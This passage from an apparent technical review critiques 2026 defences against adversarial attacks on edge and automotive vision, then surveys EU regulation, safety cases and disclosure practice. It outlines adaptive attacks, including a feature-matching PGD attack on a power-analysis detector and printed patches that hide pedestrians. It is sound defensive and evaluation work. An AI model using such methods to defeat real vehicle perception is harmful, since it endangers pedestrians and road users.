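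### AdvScan: detecting attacks from power use

A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, use this to look for adversarial examples without opening up the network:

1. Put a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's supply line and record the voltage across it while the chip computes the network's final layer.
2. For each class, record about 100 ordinary inputs. Keep one recording as a template and measure how closely the others match it.
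3. For a new input, compare its recording with the template for the class that the network predicts.
4. Raise an alarm if the match is too unusual, using a statistical threshold of one in 100,000.

Paul and Zuzak tested AdvScan on two real STM32 microcontrollers, the kind of chip the defence is meant for, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken commands. Across 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. In their threat model, the attacker can have the network's weights, for example by colluding with its owner. They also state which timings they measured and which they calculated.

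The adaptive attack is much weaker than this threat model allows. The attacker starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it until the alarm stops, then checks whether the label is still wrong. The label was correct in every trial, though the paper gives the number of trials as 20,500 in one sentence and 500 in another. The attacker never adjusts the image to make the power recording look normal. Shrinking a perturbation weakens its effect on both the label and the power use, so this test could easily miss images that fool both the network and the detector.

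The result of no false alarms also conflicts with the published formula. AdvScan's test statistic divides the new input's distance from the average match by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary matches and $n$ is their number. That quantity measures the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of individual inputs. With 100 recordings, the test would flag any input more than about $0.47s$ from the average, which includes about 64% of ordinary inputs.

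The program presumably divided by $s$ itself, in which case the threshold would produce about one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary inputs, or about nine a day at ten inputs a second. Readers can't check this, because Paul and Zuzak don't mention releasing code or data and don't say how many of the 318,400 inputs were ordinary.

The timing also calls for caution. Detection on the chip takes about 2.6 milliseconds in total, including 0.96 for the network itself. The CIFAR-10 network that Huckelberry and colleagues timed took about a quarter of a second per image on a similar processor, so 0.96 milliseconds may be the time for a much smaller network or a single layer. If so, the time AdvScan adds would be a smaller fraction of a full network's running time than these figures suggest.

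The test program also sent a signal to mark when the final layer began. A sealed commercial device would not do this. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding that moment by matching patterns in a longer recording, but they did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

### AEGIS: detecting unstable predictions

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine three detectors. The first is a network trained to sort images into six groups: clean images and five kinds of attack. The second makes ten copies of the image with small changes, such as flips, blur and JPEG compression, and measures how much the classifier's answers and internal signals vary. Adversarial examples tend to be less stable than ordinary pictures. The third turns these measurements into a verdict with an uncertainty score

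$$u=\frac{K}{K+e},$$

where $K=6$ is the number of groups and $e$ is the total evidence for all of them. With no evidence, $u$ is 1. With 54 units of evidence, it is 0.1.

AEGIS's main result is an AUROC of 92.1%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen attacked image than to a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would get 50%. Across attack types, AEGIS's AUROC ranged from 96.1% for the single-step attack to 88.3% for geometric changes such as rotation. It was 86.5% on a combination of PGD and geometric changes that AEGIS was not trained on.

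Boughdiri and colleagues deserve credit for testing unfamiliar attacks and for keeping training and test images separate. Their white-box attacker knows the classifier and targets only that, and they report no attack that also tries to fool AEGIS. An attacker targeting both could average gradients over the random copies, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing, and look for a perturbation that gives the same wrong label on all of them. The paper also omits the perturbation budgets and the number of PGD steps, so another team could not repeat the attacks it reports.

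The description also doesn't explain how the third detector can identify the kind of attack when its training data consists only of clean images. Boughdiri and colleagues offer their data on request but don't mention code, which a reader would need to find out.

They ran everything on a workstation with a laptop graphics chip and acknowledge that they have not measured speed or tested edge hardware. They still call the design well suited to real-time use on devices with limited resources. The classifier must run 11 times per picture, once on the original and once on each of the ten copies, so a device that takes 100 milliseconds per run would need at least 1.1 seconds.

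The first detector also rejects 3.8% of clean images. At ten frames per second, that would be about 23 false rejections a minute. Boughdiri and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle that slows or stops when it rejects an input. Such a shuttle would need some rule for ignoring isolated rejections.

### Comparing how an object looks with how it moves

A patch may make a car look like a pedestrian, but the car still moves like a car. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, train two classifiers on each tracked object. One uses mainly its appearance, and the other uses its position, size, speed and acceleration, including small jitters in the track. If their probabilities for class $c$ are $p_c$ and $q_c$, their disagreement is

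$$E=\sum_c (p_c-q_c)\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

With two classes, if appearance gives probabilities of 60% and 40% and motion gives 70% and 30%, $E\approx0.04$. If appearance gives 90% and 10% but motion gives 10% and 90%, $E\approx3.5$. When $E$ exceeds 0.2, the defence replaces the appearance-based label with the motion-based one.

On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, Liu and colleagues' defence corrected 92.1% of the labels that large RP2 patches had changed, compared with 86.5% for PhySense, an earlier defence based on physical consistency. Liu and colleagues used RP2 patches in training, but their defence also worked against two attacks it was not trained on.

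This paper's adaptive test is the best of the four. The attacker has the weights of both the detector and the defence and computes gradients through both.

| Attack on nuScenes | Labels corrected | Attacks missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, unaware of the defence | 92.1% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| RP2 with a smoother track | 78.6% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| RP2 with less jitter | 72.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
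| Wrong label and low disagreement together | 72.4% | 16.9% | 12.5% |

Liu and colleagues follow good practice in publishing a 20-point fall in their own result, but their test is still incomplete. They give neither the number of optimisation steps nor the number of restarts, and they don't show that the figures had levelled off. They also don't explain why false positives tripled. These are errors on objects without a patch, so an attack on other objects should not affect them if the threshold stays the same.

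The correction rate also does not show how often the patch fooled the detector. Suppose a standard patch fools the detector on 80 of 100 objects and the defence corrects 74, leaving six wrong labels. An adaptive patch might fool the detector on only 20 of 100 objects, of which the defence corrects 14, again leaving six wrong labels. The correction rate falls from 92.5% to 70%, but the attacker is no better off. An evaluation should therefore also report wrong final labels as a share of all attempts.

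The defence starts from boxes the detector has already found, so it cannot restore a pedestrian whom a patch has hidden completely. Its false-positive rate also depends on the detector. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold to keep this rate below 5%, but the rate was between 7.1% and 12.8% when they applied the defence to two other detectors without retraining.

The patches were added digitally to recorded video. The defence took 15 to 19 milliseconds per frame on a machine with two Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics cards, which is much more powerful than the edge boards described earlier. Liu and colleagues used public datasets and offer their code on request.

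### Two cameras and a vote

*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2026) uses two forward-facing cameras, one with a wide view and one with a narrow view for distant signs. The defence reduces each colour to 5 bits, smooths the image, and divides the network's scores by 3 to make its predictions less confident. It then picks the more confident of the two cameras' predictions and takes a vote over five to seven frames.

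Attack success fell from 37.4% to 18.2% with the defence. This measure covers rain, fog, glare and dirt as well as deliberate attacks. It is the share of all signs and lights that the detector missed or mislabelled, whether or not it had recognised them before the disturbance, so some of the 18.2% may be ordinary errors.

The result most relevant to a deliberate attacker comes from a separate test with PGD adapted to the defence, where the attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 26.4%. Joshi and colleagues point out that this misses their 20% target, but their conclusion mistakenly gives 18.2% as the success rate under adaptive attacks.

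Even 26.4% may be too low. The attack used EOT, which is designed for random transformations, but the steps it was meant to handle, colour reduction and score scaling, are not random. Attacking through the colour reduction requires a substitute gradient, as in BPDA, and the description of the attack doesn't mention one.

Joshi and colleagues released more than the other three teams. They published their code, trained models, random seeds and scripts for rebuilding the dataset, and they ran each experiment five times. Another team could therefore add the missing gradient and measure the effect.

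The code could also resolve a difference between two versions of the work. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) published an earlier version under the same title, with clips of at least 15 seconds and a vote that gave less weight to frames where something blocked the sign. In the 2026 version, the clips last one second and the weights depend on image sharpness, contrast and the detector's confidence. Yet both versions report the same headline accuracy and the same 18.2%. The 2026 version does correct the earlier description of the score scaling as "defensive distillation", which would have involved training a second network.

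The vote delays a decision by 167 to 233 milliseconds, during which a car at 95 km/h travels up to 6.1 metres. Joshi and colleagues attribute 12% of highway errors to this delay in one passage and 24.1% in another. They also photographed printed signs in 15 scenarios with rain, glare, dirt or obstructions, which they say is too few for firm conclusions. None of the scenarios used a pattern designed by an attacker.

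### The four defences side by side

"Missing" in the table means that the paper does not give the information.

| Item | AdvScan | AEGIS | Appearance and motion | Two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Changes inputs, may have the weights, cannot touch the device | Has the classifier's weights; knowledge of the detector missing | Has all weights, cannot control the tracker | Several levels, up to full knowledge of the defence |
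| Adaptive attack | Yes | Missing | Yes, three | Yes, two |
| Strength of that attack | Weak: ignores the power recording when designing the image | – | Fairly strong: follows gradients through the defence; steps and restarts missing | Uncertain: substitute gradient for rounding missing |
| Hardware | Two STM32 microcontrollers | Workstation with a laptop graphics chip | Two RTX A6000 cards | Four A100 cards |
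| Runtime | Missing | PyTorch | Missing | PyTorch |
| Numeric precision | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Input | Standard datasets | Standard datasets | Recorded video with digital patches | Recorded video with digital changes, and 15 photographed scenarios |
| Latency | 2.6 ms on the chip | Missing, as the paper acknowledges | 15–19 ms | 16.6 ms, plus 167–233 ms for the vote |
| Energy per frame | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
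| False alarms on clean input | None, but number of clean inputs missing | 3.8% at the first stage | 4.1%, or 7.1–12.8% with other detectors | Missing; proposed for future work |
| Effect on the whole system | Missing | Missing | Missing | Preliminary simulator result |
| Release | Missing | Data on request; code missing | Code on request, public datasets | Public code, models and dataset scripts |

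The defence with the most complete release ran on data-centre hardware, and the only one tested on small chips has no stated release. None of the four papers reports energy use, even AdvScan, whose setup already includes a resistor in the supply line.

### A stronger test of AdvScan

AdvScan reports the most striking result of the four. Because it records the chip's power draw only during the final layer, an attack could test it directly by altering an image so that this layer receives almost the same numbers as it would from an ordinary image of another class. The chip should then perform almost the same arithmetic and draw almost the same power.

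Let $h(x)$ be the numbers that enter the final layer for image $x$, and let $x'$ be an ordinary image that the network assigns to a different class. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x')\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The attacker needs the network's weights, which AdvScan's threat model allows, but doesn't need a model of the chip's power use. The attacker can run PGD on a server to find the images, using a straight-through estimator for any rounding. The tester then runs those images on the microcontroller and counts a success only if the label is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the image.

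The tester should mix altered and ordinary images in random order. If all the ordinary recordings came first, a slow change in temperature could make the two groups differ. As controls, the test also needs images with random noise of the same size as the alterations, and ordinary images that the network misclassifies. If AdvScan flags these too, it detects unusual inputs in general, and its false-alarm rate will depend on how often such inputs occur.

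A thousand images at each of several budgets would be enough, because no successes in 1,000 attempts would put this attack's success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That result should considerably raise confidence in AdvScan, provided that more steps and restarts did not change it and that the altered images did produce the wrong label. If most of the images escaped detection, the miss rate of 40 in 318,400 would apply only to attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

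### Picture quality is a poor substitute for an attack

Some evaluations of preprocessing defences measure how closely the cleaned picture resembles the original. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r},$$

where $r$ is the typical difference between the two pictures in brightness levels, calculated as a root mean square. A difference of 2.55 levels gives 40 decibels, and higher scores mean closer pictures.

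Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested whether this score predicts protection. They tried six kinds of preprocessing, in 14 settings, on 500 images with three networks: ResNet-50 and two designs for small devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 at the smallest perturbation budget.

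| Preprocessing | PSNR | Correct labels restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing colours to 4 bits | 34.36 dB | 52.23% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 36.63 dB | 31.21% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 38.26 dB | 22.08% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 37.39 dB | 15.71% |

The method with the lowest PSNR in this table restored the most labels. Over all 14 settings, the rank correlation between PSNR and protection was −0.31 for ResNet-50 and 0.09 for MobileNetV2, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Neither value differs significantly from zero. Mukta and colleagues conclude that PSNR and protection are unrelated. Fourteen settings are too few to prove that, but the result is a good reason not to choose a defence by PSNR.

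They also report that preprocessing works much worse on the two small designs, where the best result was 25.99% on MobileNetV2 and 0.6% on EfficientNetB0. They state clearly that they used only the single-step attack and an attacker unaware of the defence, so a stronger attacker should do better. They ran the networks on an ordinary processor in Google's cloud, not on an edge device.

The PSNR figures that Mukta and colleagues report cast doubt on their EfficientNetB0 result. The attacked pictures scored 4.56 decibels at every budget, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 150 of the 255 brightness levels. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and leave EfficientNetB0 out of the quality comparison, but still treat its near-zero recovery as a main finding. If a scaling fault had ruined the attacked pictures, the attack would succeed at any budget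 and no filter could restore the labels, which is what they observed. Saving and inspecting a few of those pictures would probably show whether this happened.

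## What standards and law ask developers to document

The four papers above left out items from a checklist that researchers are free to ignore. Carmakers also have legal duties, but few of these deal directly with adversarial tests. Some cars have a camera behind the windscreen that detects pedestrians and brakes the car if the driver doesn't. Must the maker of such a camera state a threat model, test against an attacker who knows the defence, and keep records that would let others repeat the test?

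UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is binding in the EU. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but it applies to cars mainly through other legislation. The international standards are voluntary, although customers and approval authorities may expect manufacturers to follow them. The NIST taxonomy cited earlier is guidance with no legal force.

| Document | Status for this car | Threat model | Attacker who knows the defence | Records |
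|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU | Risk assessment against a list of threats | Not specified | Open to the approval authority, kept for at least 10 years after production ends |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but mainly indirect for cars | Not required by name | Not specified | Test logs and signed reports, for authorities |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Voluntary | Threat scenarios and attack paths | Affects the risk rating | A documented cybersecurity case |
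| ISO 21448 (safety without faults) | Voluntary | Deliberate attacks excluded | Excluded | Safety tests only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI safety in vehicles) | Voluntary | Attacks not named in its scope | Not specified | A safety argument for the AI component |
| ISO/IEC 24029 (neural-network robustness) | Voluntary | A range of input changes, with no attacker | Irrelevant to a formal proof | Test plan and results |
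| NIST AI 100-2 | Guidance | Vocabulary for writing one | Recommended | No set format |

### Approval before sale

In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle against safety and environmental rules before it goes on sale, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *AI Act and the Auto Sector*. UN Regulation 155 has been part of this process for all new cars since July 2024. The maker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. For each type, the maker must assess the risks and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of the security measures.

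An annex lists threats the maker has to consider. One is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the annex gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A printed pattern on a pedestrian's coat fits this entry only loosely, because the camera records the coat correctly and the error arises in the network. A careful maker would include such patterns anyway, but another could argue that the list doesn't cover them.

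The regulation also doesn't say what a test record must contain. A maker could keep its files for the required ten years, and still nobody could rerun the attack if the files lacked the trained weights or the attack code.

### How far the AI Act reaches cars

The AI Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products. But Annex I divides those products into two sections, and vehicles under type-approval law are in Section B. According to the copy held by ETO, an online archive of AI policy, Article 2(2) of the original Act applied only a handful of articles to Section B products, and Article 15, on robustness and cybersecurity, was not one of them.

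The amendment of July 2026 kept this arrangement. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) describe Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, and say that corresponding requirements are expected in vehicle law "in due course". Article 107, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 107 AI Act*, links the Act to vehicle law by requiring the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Commission must therefore consider Article 15, but does not have to copy it into those rules.

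The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties, which now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, gives "vehicle safety components" as an example of what the 2028 date covers. This is hard to reconcile with the recital. For an emergency brake approved under vehicle law, the relevant date is when the vehicle rules change, and the recital sets no deadline for that.

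The roadside person detector described earlier, by contrast, probably has to comply with Article 15 from December 2027, because Annex III covers safety components in the management of road traffic. The same network could therefore be subject to Article 15 when installed at the roadside before any equivalent rule applies to it in a car.

Whether a product counts as a safety component depends largely on the purpose the supplier declares. The amendment defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes functions that serve only convenience, performance or user assistance. A detector that lights a warning sign at a crossing clearly has a safety purpose, but one that counts pedestrians to reduce waiting times might not, even if both run the same software.

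### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial examples appear under cybersecurity, where makers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". A "robustness report" could therefore cover fog and a dirty lens without covering adversarial attacks.

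Annex IV of the Act requires the maker to describe its test data, metrics and cybersecurity measures, and to include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The maker must keep this file for ten years. The annex does not mention the attacker's knowledge, the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps, so a file could be complete without showing how strong the tested attacks were.

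The research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has turned Article 15 into a list of evidence with the same name. One yes-or-no item is whether the maker has completed and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. SHIELD's developers could have answered yes in 2018, even though the attacker in their tests did not know the defence existed. A more useful question would be what accuracy remained under the strongest attack tried and what that attacker knew.

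Legal scholars Nolte and colleagues also identify shortcomings in the wording of Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They offer their analysis as a basis for standards and measurement methods. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage such methods.

European standards bodies are supposed to fill the gap with harmonised standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, a maker that follows it can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 cites delays in preparing these standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Until a suitable standard exists, each maker has to argue for itself that its level of robustness is appropriate.

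A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, but only as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers that part. Someone testing a roadside camera should therefore check whether the declaration is based on any adversarial tests or only on matters such as passwords and software updates.

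### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO/SAE 21434 comes closest to the threat models used in research. The maker identifies what an attacker might damage, describes possible attack paths and rates how feasible each one is. A common method bases this rating on the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attack needs. An attack that needs confidential knowledge is rated less feasible, and so usually lower risk.

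A difficulty rating can mislead when the attack uses an adversarial patch. Designing the patch may take an expert, a captured car and several weeks, but someone who downloads the finished pattern needs only a printer to make and wear it. If the manufacturer rates only the designer's work, the attack looks difficult, so the rating should also cover people who download the pattern.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A coat whose ordinary pattern happens to confuse the detector is within its scope, while a coat designed to do so belongs in the cybersecurity assessment. Both coats cause the same kind of detection failure, so the safety and cybersecurity teams need to share results.

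ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Its scope doesn't mention attackers, so a manufacturer that wants adversarial results in its safety argument has to take them from its cybersecurity work.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to measure the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part explains how to use formal methods, which can prove, for example, that no change to the input within a given range alters the network's answer. Like the guarantees of certified patch defences, this proof holds even against attackers who know the defence, but only for changes within that range.

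NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the most direct about adaptive attacks. Its definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of any defence, so the main test in the patch benchmark does not qualify. Vassilev and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and to report both its robustness and its effect on ordinary accuracy. They also complain that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare. They deliberately leave open how much risk an organisation should accept.

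### From a hazard to a piece of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a hazard, works back to the possible causes, sets a requirement for each cause, and gives evidence that the system meets that requirement.

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), by Willers, Sudholt and two colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, listed nine concerns about neural networks in cars. One was that small or deliberate changes to the input can cause errors. To address it, the engineers advised makers to start by choosing a threat model for each case and justifying the choice, since no default existed. They considered attacks on stored pixels probably negligible, because the attacker would have to break into each car. They were more worried about patches, which work from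 outside the car.

For the emergency brake, the argument might run like this:

1. **Hazard:** the car hits a pedestrian because it brakes too late.
2. **Cause:** a printed pattern on the pedestrian's clothing delays detection.
3. **Requirement:** at 50 km/h on a dry road, the car must stop before reaching a pedestrian who is in view from 40 metres.
4. **Evidence:** repeated drives towards a dummy wearing patterns that testers designed with full knowledge of the detector and its defence.
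5. **Assumptions:** daylight, one pattern of limited size, and no tampering with the car.

A detection score alone can't support the requirement. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop. If the dummy is visible from 40 metres, the car has 28 metres, or two seconds, to detect it before braking must begin. A pattern that hides the dummy for one second is therefore harmless, but one that hides it until the car is 8 metres away leads to a collision at about 29 km/h. These figures ignore the brief delay before the brakes take full effect.

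Willers and colleagues make a similar point about common metrics, which give the same weight to a pedestrian 500 metres away as to one right in front of the car. They also regard a single missed frame as much less serious than several in a row.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of drives. Suppose the maker claims that the car stops in time in at least 99% of drives with a given pattern. If the true rate were just 99%, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n=299$. The maker therefore needs 299 successful drives in a row to support the claim with 95% confidence. This calculation covers only chance variation with that pattern. A more effective attack pattern might defeat the brake every time, so the file also has to show how hard the testers searched for one.

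A failed test belongs in the safety case too. The developer might respond by adding radar, restricting where the function operates or monitoring for the attack pattern during operation. Willers and colleagues point out that a developer who adds a network to detect attacks must also argue that this network is robust.

They hoped that future standards would define suitable threat models for each field, and left open how much testing is enough. None of the documents in the table sets a threat model or pass mark for an emergency-brake camera, so the maker and whoever reviews its case still have to decide both.

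### GuardAI

The EU also funds research on these problems through GuardAI, a project on secure AI for edge devices that runs from October 2024 to September 2027. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's three test cases: 5G networks, connected cars and drones that monitor infrastructure. The project's first technical report on defences, *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), prioritises clear threat assumptions and reproducible evaluations.

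The project's clearest achievement so far is speed. VisionGuard, a diffusion purifier, cuts the number of purification steps from about 1,000 to as few as 30, and a smaller version trained to imitate it is faster still. On an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX, an edge board, the smaller version cleaned a CIFAR-10 image in 0.14 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for standard purification. For larger pictures of faces, the time fell from 214 seconds to 3.1, which is still too slow for a live camera.

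The robustness results are less convincing. On the face pictures, which the network classifies as smiling or not, VisionGuard kept 78.40% accuracy under an attack combining BPDA and EOT, compared with 55.73% for standard purification. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the gain to VisionGuard's fixed sequence of steps, which they say masks the gradient and makes BPDA ineffective. That explanation undermines the result, because masking the gradient does not make a network robust. Savva and colleagues nevertheless present the smaller version's 74.3% as higher robustness against strong adaptive attacks.

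Another warning sign is that VisionGuard's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower under a single-step attack (68.5%) than under PGD (82.38%), which should be the stronger attack. The description gives neither the perturbation budget nor the number of attack steps. A better test would compute the gradient through all 30 purification steps, as Kassis and colleagues did for DiffPure. This should be easier than it was for DiffPure because there are so few steps and no random choices between them.

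LightPure, a lighter filter for networks that find the road and lane lines, adds less than 0.5% to the size of the network it protects and processes 17 frames per second. It alternates between removing fine detail that looks like an attack and using a small network to restore real edges. The test attack targeted only the road-finding network, so the published recovery applies to an attacker who ignores the filter. Planned next steps include testing against stronger white-box attacks.

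GuardAI's patch results need similar care. A plain grey square cut a drone detector's AP from 0.993 to 0.165, slightly more than a square of random pixels did. GuardAI placed the squares on the objects, which are often tiny in drone images, so much of the effect may come from covering them up. The starting AP is also unusually high for VisDrone, a difficult aerial image dataset, which suggests that the chosen scenes were easy or already seen in training. GuardAI leaves patches optimised to fool the detector for future work.

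Savva and colleagues list as future work evaluation protocols that connect robustness measurements to the AI Act and international standards. Such protocols may be more useful to makers than any existing result. If they specify the attacker's knowledge and the minimum attack effort, they could supply what Annex IV leaves out.

### Publishing enough to repeat a test

Developers can satisfy an authority with all of this documentation and still leave the public unable to check a claim. The case for publishing it is strong. Because Sabre's developers had released their code, Carlini was able to find the line that hid the defence's weakness. An official who only reran that code would probably have approved the result.

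Carmakers reasonably object to publishing a print-ready pattern that stops a car already on sale from detecting people, because anyone could use it and replacing the car's network may take months of retraining and approval. Unlike an ordinary software bug, the weakness may also survive the update, because no known training method removes adversarial examples altogether.

Some details of a test are more dangerous to publish than others. The threat model, number of attack steps and results under each condition are very useful to another tester but of little use to an attacker. Attack code helps both, although a skilled attacker with a captured car could write it anyway. Finished adversarial patterns and the weights of a deployed product give the most help to people who could not otherwise mount an attack. A maker can therefore publish the threat model, step count and results at once, and restrict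 access to the patterns and weights.

In a confidential audit, an outside auditor receives the restricted weights, attack code and patterns under an agreement, then publishes the threat model and the result. RobustBench already tests networks whose weights stay private. The maker can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the sealed files, so that a later auditor can confirm the files are unchanged.

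The public then has to trust the auditor's skill. The contract should give the auditor time to design new attacks, and allow publication of a bad result. A second auditor with the same files could check whether the first missed anything.

Staged release eventually makes more of the material public. Security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw in private and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Fixing a car may take longer, but the delay should have an end date, or the maker has little reason to hurry. Permanent secrecy also prevents replication. In the tests on commercial cars, the models remain anonymous, so another team cannot repeat the drives with the same four cars.
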